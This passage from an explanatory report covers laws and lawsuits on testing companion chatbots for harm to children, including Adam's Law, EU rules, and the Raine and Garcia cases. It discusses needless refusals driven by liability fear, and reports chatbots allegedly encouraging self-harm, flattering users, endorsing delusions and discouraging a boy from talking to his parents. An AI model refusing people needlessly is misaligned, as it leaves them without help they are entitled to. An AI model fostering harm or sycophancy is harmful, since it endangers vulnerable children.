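For the useful file, the company simulates 600 teenagers. Without memory, the chatbot responds badly to 6 of them. With memory, the number rises to 18, often because the chatbot reopens an earlier conversation about self-harm or dieting. The company stops the memory from recalling these topics, runs 600 new simulations and finds 7 failures. With samples of this size, however, the true failure rate could still be about 1.3 percentage points higher with memory than without it, which would more than double the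 original 1%. The company has probably complied with the law at 7 failures, and it might also have complied at 12, because the requirement to "reasonably mitigate" sets no numerical limit.

The law is much more specific about the memory setting. For children under 16, memory must be off unless a parent turns it on, and nobody can turn it on if the account isn't linked to a parent's. For those aged 16 and 17, the text seems to allow memory by default if the operator has effective controls, such as blocking the recall of high-risk topics. Information needed to keep a child safe doesn't count as memory, so the app could still carry a note about suicidal thoughts from one conversation to the next. The file should record how the company tested each control, because an auditor may later ask about the tests.

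### Audits and confidentiality

An operator must have an independent auditor examine its compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release if it first releases a chatbot after that date. Further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives it an incentive to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

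Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits, but not from the risk assessment. Because the exemption depends on the company's size rather than the product's danger, the largest developers will need auditors, while many specialist companion apps probably won't.

Auditors check whether the operator has policies that meet the law and has followed them. They must describe the operator's mitigations and how these were tested for effectiveness, but they don't have to test the chatbot themselves. An operator that faithfully carried out a weak test could therefore get a good report.

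The law contains two versions of the audit section. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Newsom signed that bill on 9 September, according to CIO Dive, and California laws normally take effect the following January, so the second version will probably apply. That version leaves rules on the auditor's independence to other law and omits some items from the required report, including the audit's methodology and the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury. The official summary of Adam's Law still mentions the signature.

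The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit, which the operator must post within 90 days. The Attorney General receives a somewhat fuller summary and can request the whole report "for cause", but the operator may redact trade secrets, and the report remains confidential. The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes its safeguards in general terms. It doesn't have to publish the risk assessment, so outside researchers may never learn how many conversations the operator tested or what it counted as a failure.

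### Penalties and lawsuits by families

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a court found that a missing assessment had affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

for negligence, or $150 million if the operator had skipped it on purpose. The law doesn't explain which children a missing document affects, however, and a company would certainly argue that the answer is none.

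A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over violations of five groups of duties:

- a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm
- usage reminders and similar safeguards
- default settings, which cover memory, notifications, a one-hour limit on each session and a two-hour limit on each day
- notices that the chatbot is an AI
- reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and excessive flattery

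Emotional harm has to amount to serious emotional distress. Families can't use Adam's Law to sue over a missing or careless risk assessment, a missing audit, or a failure to mitigate a risk that the assessment identified. Only prosecutors can enforce those duties, but families can still sue under other laws.

A company worried about lawsuits will therefore put most of its effort into the 14 behaviours. This is a reasonable result, because testers can turn "discouraging the child from taking breaks" into a rubric far more easily than "severe emotional harm". But testing for the 14 behaviours only measures what the product does, and the assessment was the part of the law that could have required companies to measure outcomes.

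### The vetoed bill and the argument over harm

A year earlier, the legislature had passed a much stricter bill. AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or engaging a child in sexually explicit interactions. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025. He called such interactions abhorrent but feared that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he also argued that keeping young people away from AI would not prepare them for a future in which it is everywhere.

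Read literally, AB 1064 allowed no failures, and no maker could have shown that its chatbot met that standard. Courts might have read "foreseeably" more generously, but a cautious company would probably have shut minors out. The veto was reasonable on that point, but it didn't justify leaving a limit out of the next law. Legislators could have set a maximum failure rate on a named test or required each company to publish its own.

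Industry groups objected that Adam's Law did not make clear what it required. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter, five trade groups accepted that financial harm, privacy and discrimination have established legal meanings. But they argued that a standard of emotional harm to a "reasonable child" forces companies and auditors to guess how a hypothetical child would react, because "child" covers everyone under 18 and children differ widely in resilience. They added that researchers who have spent their careers studying technology's effects have not reached clear conclusions.

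A company can reduce this difficulty by naming an age group, a scale and a smallest effect of concern before it tests. The vagueness also helps companies, because each can choose the definition that its product is most likely to satisfy. The California Chamber of Commerce had a stronger objection to requiring data from actual use, which a new chatbot can't have before release. A company updating an existing product does have such data, but legislators dropped the requirement for both new products and updates.

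Many children's groups thought the bill was too weak. Children Now and Encode supported it but wanted it strengthened. The Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective would not fully support it unless legislators added elements of a chatbot bill recently passed in New York, which builds on AB 1064, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

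They got part of this. After the July hearing, legislators added the rules on romantic interest, emotional reliance and claims of a special understanding of the child. But they also removed punitive damages and replaced annual audits with audits every two years.

### Other states

SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, took effect in January 2026. It bars a chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains and publishes a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, but the operator doesn't have to show before release that the protocol works. Advocates found the law too weak, and KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reported that online safety groups and the state's paediatricians had withdrawn their support.

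The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law may leave a gap. SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours for known minors and reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Adam's Law deletes these duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't begin until 1 July. Nothing in the enacted text covers the six months in between.

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol and to regularly remind users that they are not human. Like SB 243, the law requires safeguards but not evidence. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The state's Attorney General published draft rules in August.

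Elsewhere, much of the debate is about when a company must treat a user as a child. A Hawaii bill applies its disclosure rules only if the company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Some safety advocates fear that companies could avoid these rules by not asking users their age. Adam's Law prevents this by requiring operators either to determine each user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have also tried to shape state rules to exempt some key products.

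Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives a company a defence against some claims if it files a policy with the state that includes testing before release. The tests should ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A non-inferiority trial could in principle test this, at least for common harms. Illinois prohibited AI therapy without a licensed professional the same year, however good the evidence.

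### Wellness products and medical devices

Under federal law, the evidence a mental health chatbot needs depends largely on what its maker claims. If the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, it is a medical device. A new kind of device generally needs the FDA's authorisation, which requires evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective. If the maker offers it only to encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example by helping people relax, the FDA's device rules generally don't apply and the maker needs no evidence before sale. The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products in January 2026 but kept this distinction.

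Two apps could therefore have the same conversation with the same depressed user, and only the one advertised as a treatment for depression would have needed a trial. The rule gives companies a reason to make modest claims, but these do little to protect a user who treats the app as a therapist anyway. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device.

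Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child, unless the maker designed the chatbot for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a device. A wellness app for Californian teenagers will therefore need tests that show where general advice about sleep becomes treatment for insomnia. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill didn't draw this line clearly, and the final text doesn't either.

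### The European Union

The EU has two main laws that could require evidence about a chatbot before sale. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, allows companies to sell only safe products. A safe product presents no risk in normal or foreseeable use, or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection. Before sale, the manufacturer must analyse the risks and prepare technical documentation, which authorities can ask to see. The preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products, especially for children. The regulation is close to the general duty that California dropped. However, it defines a product as an "item", which covers a physical gadget with a chatbot inside more clearly than an app with no hardware.

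The EU's AI Act requires less of the maker of an ordinary companion chatbot. The maker must ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. It also must not use manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. But it doesn't have to file evidence that its product avoids these practices.

The Act sets stricter rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that evaluates pupils' learning in schools and AI that infers emotions from a person's voice or face, so some AI tutors and voice companions could qualify. Makers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. They choose the thresholds themselves and in most cases certify their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission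 proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

| Law | Evidence needed before sale | Who supplies it | Who must check it before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law | Risk assessment, if children are admitted | Operator | Usually nobody; from 2029, an auditor in some cases |
| SB 243 and New York's law | None, only safeguards | – | – |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Optional tests, in return for a legal defence | Supplier | Nobody |
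| FDA rules, wellness product | None | – | – |
| FDA rules, new kind of medical device | Evidence of safety and effectiveness | Maker | FDA |
| EU product safety regulation | Risk analysis and technical file | Manufacturer | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbot | None about psychological harm | – | – |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Provider | Usually the provider itself |

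A company that sells in both places can save some work because Adam's Law accepts an assessment written for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar. A European risk analysis that considered children's mental health might qualify, but one that covered only overheating batteries would not.

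## Who must prove what after someone is harmed

Most of these laws let the maker decide how thoroughly to test, and few outsiders see the results before release. If a user is harmed and the family sues, a court can order the company to hand over its records. But the family usually has the burden of proof, and it has to show much more than poor testing.

### What a claimant has to show

In a product liability case, the claimant normally has to show that the thing is a product, that it had a defect, that the defect caused an injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. The standard of proof is usually "more likely than not".

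Most US states recognise strict liability for defective products, which means the claimant can win without proving that the maker was careless. Classing a chatbot as a product brings in this body of law, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of teaching slides from George Mason University. If the chatbot is a service, the claimant generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company had a duty to take care and failed to do so. Companies may dispute that duty. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

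Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove. A suicide tends to have several causes, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act and therefore not legally caused by the defendant. With psychosis or dependence, the illness or loneliness may have come before the heavy use and led to it. Dependence may not count as an injury if no doctor has diagnosed a condition.

Defendants can also point to other possible causes of harm in a claimant's life. Before a round of trials over social media and teenagers' mental health, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged violence in the teenagers' homes, as Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports.

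### A higher risk and one person's injury

Showing that a chatbot raises the risk of a crisis among its users doesn't show that it caused any particular user's crisis. Take the earlier example in which two people in 1,000 would have had a crisis anyway and the chatbot raises this to three. The relative risk is 3/2 = 1.5, and the share of crises that the chatbot caused is

(relative risk − 1) / relative risk = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

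If 30,000 of a chatbot's ten million users have a crisis, and the chatbot caused 10,000 of those crises, a claimant with only these figures has a one in three chance of being among the 10,000. All 30,000 would therefore lose if they relied on these figures alone. If the relative risk were above 2, all of them could win, including those the chatbot had not harmed.

The formula also assumes that the chatbot never prevents a crisis. If it prevented one per 1,000 users and caused two, the total would still rise from two to three, but the chatbot would have caused two of the three. A trial's totals alone can't show whether this happened.

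Claimants therefore need evidence about the individual, and chatbot cases often have plenty because the conversations survive. A transcript can show that a few hours before a boy died, a chatbot discouraged him from talking to his parents, but not what he would have done if it had answered differently. The randomised trials described earlier don't settle this for either side, because they found small average effects but included few people in crisis.

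### California's rule on design defects

California moves part of the burden of proof to the maker, under a rule that Tobriner (1978) set out for the state's Supreme Court in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*. Ray Barker was filling in for the usual operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped out and was hit by falling lumber. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms, a roll bar and seat belts. The defendants blamed his inexperience and argued that seat belts would have made it harder to escape. The jury found for the defendants 10 to 2, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly.

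Under *Barker*, a claimant can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk and benefit:** the design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

When weighing risks and benefits, the jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Tobriner put this burden on the maker because the evidence is mostly technical and the maker has it. The jury judges the product with hindsight, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

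If a family challenged ChatGPT's memory or sycophancy, OpenAI would have to show that the feature did more good than harm compared with a safer alternative. Showing that ChatGPT helps millions of people with their homework would not be enough, because the comparison is between designs.

The claimant still has to produce enough evidence of causation for a jury to accept. This includes evidence that the person was using the product in an intended or foreseeable way, as a California appeal court explained in 2010 in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi. In a case about a General Motors bus, the Supreme Court of California found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether a design defect had caused the injuries of a passenger thrown from a seat with no handrail within reach. Judging whether a falling passenger would have grabbed a rail is much easier than judging whether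 a suicidal teenager would have called a helpline if a chatbot had ended the conversation.

Missing evidence therefore hurts different sides at different points in a case. If nobody has studied whether a feature can cause a crisis, the family may fail to prove causation. If the family does prove it, the maker has to defend the feature's benefits, which is harder without data on them.

### How each side would use the test records

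| Record | The family's argument | The maker's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A failed test and no fix | The company knew of the danger | The test used extreme cases that rarely occur |
| A passed test | The test was too short, or measured only replies | The company took reasonable care |
| No test | A careful company would have looked | No accepted test existed |
| A later fix | A safer design was feasible | The company didn't yet know how to build it |

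Passing a test helps a company most in a negligence case, where it can help show reasonable care. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defence, but the result can still be evidence that the danger was small. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on what was tested. A company whose chatbot scored 99% on single messages would have trouble relying on that score if the user had talked to the chatbot for months.

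OpenAI's own figures could help families whose relatives used GPT-4o. In the clinicians' ratings described earlier, the October 2025 model gave about half as many undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm as GPT-4o, which suggests that a safer design was possible. California generally doesn't allow later improvements as evidence of negligence, but it does allow them in strict liability cases. OpenAI could answer that the improvement depended on later research, and that halving the number of bad replies doesn't show that any particular person would have lived.

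### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the company had given its characters human mannerisms, failed to check users' ages and left out content filters, according to *ChatGPT will see you now* (2025), an Advocate Magazine article by a lawyer who favours such suits. Google and Character.AI's two founders were also defendants.

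Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This early ruling assumed Garcia's allegations were true, and it doesn't bind courts in other states. Advocate Magazine writes that a California court has also recognised language model platforms as products, but the decision it cites is about social media.

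Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide whether the app was defective or caused her son's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reports in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring many of its staff. Even families who prove their case against a bankrupt company may have to share whatever is left with its other creditors.

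### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, after whom California named its new law. They allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. They also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is the consumer expectations test from *Barker* (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 law journal post). If that argument succeeds, OpenAI can't defend the design by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

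OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It blames his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product, and points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide, according to TechSpot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", PC Gamer reports.

The misuse defence looks weak on foreseeability. A company that writes a rule against discussing suicide has evidently foreseen that users might discuss it. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning supports this, though the company published it six months after Adam died. OpenAI has a stronger defence on causation, because it can argue that Adam had been at risk for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI states in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that its response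 includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

The Raine family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam Raine did. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both counts could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the same harmful conversation. A jury would learn more from what ChatGPT wrote after each referral than from either count.

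In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. Seven of the other claimants had argued in their petition that OpenAI released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing". According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI argues that it is a service. The claims about rushed testing remain allegations.

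A federal court may address the same questions separately. According to the Daily Journal (2026), a federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit brought on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, even though a related case was under way in state court.

### Claims about safety

State governments have avoided the problem of proving individual causation by suing over safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. The eight states also allege that OpenAI did too little safety testing between releases. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers, which doesn't require proof that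 ChatGPT caused any one person's death. Test records are central to such a case because they show what the company knew when it made the claim.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has similar powers over deceptive claims. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, both before and after release. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the orders would help it understand the industry, and they contained no accusations of lawbreaking. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, and it had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company did anything wrong.

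### The EU's new rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, answers several questions that American courts are still arguing over. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, however the company supplies it. It covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A diagnosed psychosis or depression would therefore count, while loneliness or a strong attachment to a chatbot probably wouldn't. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude liability, although a court can reduce compensation if the user was partly at fault.

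The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.

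Another presumption, which may matter most for chatbots, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a companion app agrees for months with a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him, and he is admitted to hospital with psychosis. His lawyers obtain test records showing that the app often endorsed delusions, which is good evidence of a defect. Whether the app caused his psychosis is less certain, because the company can argue that psychosis is not a typical result of talking to an agreeable chatbot, and there is too little research to settle the question.

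A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. It depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on its own failure to look. If a published test costing about $220 would have found the fault, the defence will probably fail.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. A directive binds governments, not private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a family generally can't use the new rules against a chatbot's maker until that country adopts them.

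### A duty of care and the fear of refusals

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, a legal obligation called a duty of care. Companies would show they had met it by testing for children's safety and publishing the results. The law would settle whether a duty exists, which OpenAI disputes in the Florida shooting case. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the law could also let families sue companies for not testing, which Adam's Law doesn't.

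OpenAI had already tested its models for users under 18, so such a law would have led it to catch the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens only if the law had required better tests. The group's suggestion that the law would probably have led OpenAI to catch them is therefore doubtful.

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers and Ray Yeh of the University of Akron's law school argue that liability would make chatbots worse for people in distress. They expect companies to protect themselves by pushing a crisis line at any mention of distress or by ending the conversation, which would make some users feel ashamed or stop talking. They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, since anything they build could lead to a lawsuit when it fails. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said that the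 app had helped them avoid suicide. They suggest that lawmakers consider legal shields like Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

The Replika figure relies on users' own accounts and has no comparison group, so it can't show how many lives the app saved. The article also exaggerates the legal risk when it says companies would be liable for any conversation later linked to harm. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But companies face legal bills and bad publicity even when they win, so the fear of being sued may change their behaviour.

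The concern about refusals is more persuasive. In the earlier example, making a model more cautious helped ten people at risk but led it to refuse 891 others needlessly. Harm to the ten might have led to lawsuits, while the 891 are unlikely to sue over being given a phone number. The company therefore has a financial reason to make the model more cautious even when doing so causes more harm than good.

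Google's response to a lawsuit could support either side. In March 2026 a family claimed that Gemini had coached a man to suicide. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google announced a more prominent crisis feature a month later, and that experts think court rulings seem to be the most effective way to prompt such measures. But Google had said that Gemini repeatedly referred the man to a hotline. If so, making the hotline more visible may protect Google more than users like him.

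A well-written duty of care could avoid much of this problem. Companies would have to test for needless refusals and abandoned conversations as well as dangerous replies, and would be judged on both. VERA-MH already penalises such refusals. Lawmakers could also give companies limited protection for testing and fixing what they find, as Utah does. General protection would be a mistake because it would cover companies that had never tested.

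### Whether liability rewards testing

The answer depends on what the company has to pay for. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new companion chatbot has a fault that would do $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million and catches the fault 80% of the time, and fixing it costs $5 million. If the company must pay for all the harm, its expected costs are:

- without the test: 0.20 × 100 = $20 million
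- with the test: 1 + 0.16 × 5 + 0.04 × 100 = $5.8 million

Testing is worthwhile, but if the company were liable only for faults it knew about, not testing would cost it nothing, while testing and fixing would cost $1.8 million. Negligence law is meant to remove this incentive to skip testing by holding a company responsible for what a careful company should have known, but a family then has to prove that a careful company would have run the test.

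Strict liability can fail too, because many harmed users never sue, can't prove causation or settle for less than their loss. Let q be the share of the harm that the company expects to pay for. Testing is worthwhile if

20 × q > 1.8 + 4 × q

or q > 0.11. A company that expects to pay for less than about a ninth of the harm would save money by not testing, even under strict liability. A start-up that could go bankrupt before any judgment may well expect to pay less than that.

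Internal documents give companies another reason not to look for faults. If a company finds a fault and releases the product anyway, the test report may persuade a jury to award punitive damages, which are meant to punish and can exceed the loss. This risk encourages companies to fix the faults they find, but it also tempts them to run fewer tests, keep vague records or have lawyers commission the work in the hope of keeping it confidential. *Barker* and the EU directive reduce that temptation by making missing evidence count against the maker, but *Barker* does so only after the family has enough evidence of causation. A law that requires testing before release works even when no family could win a case.
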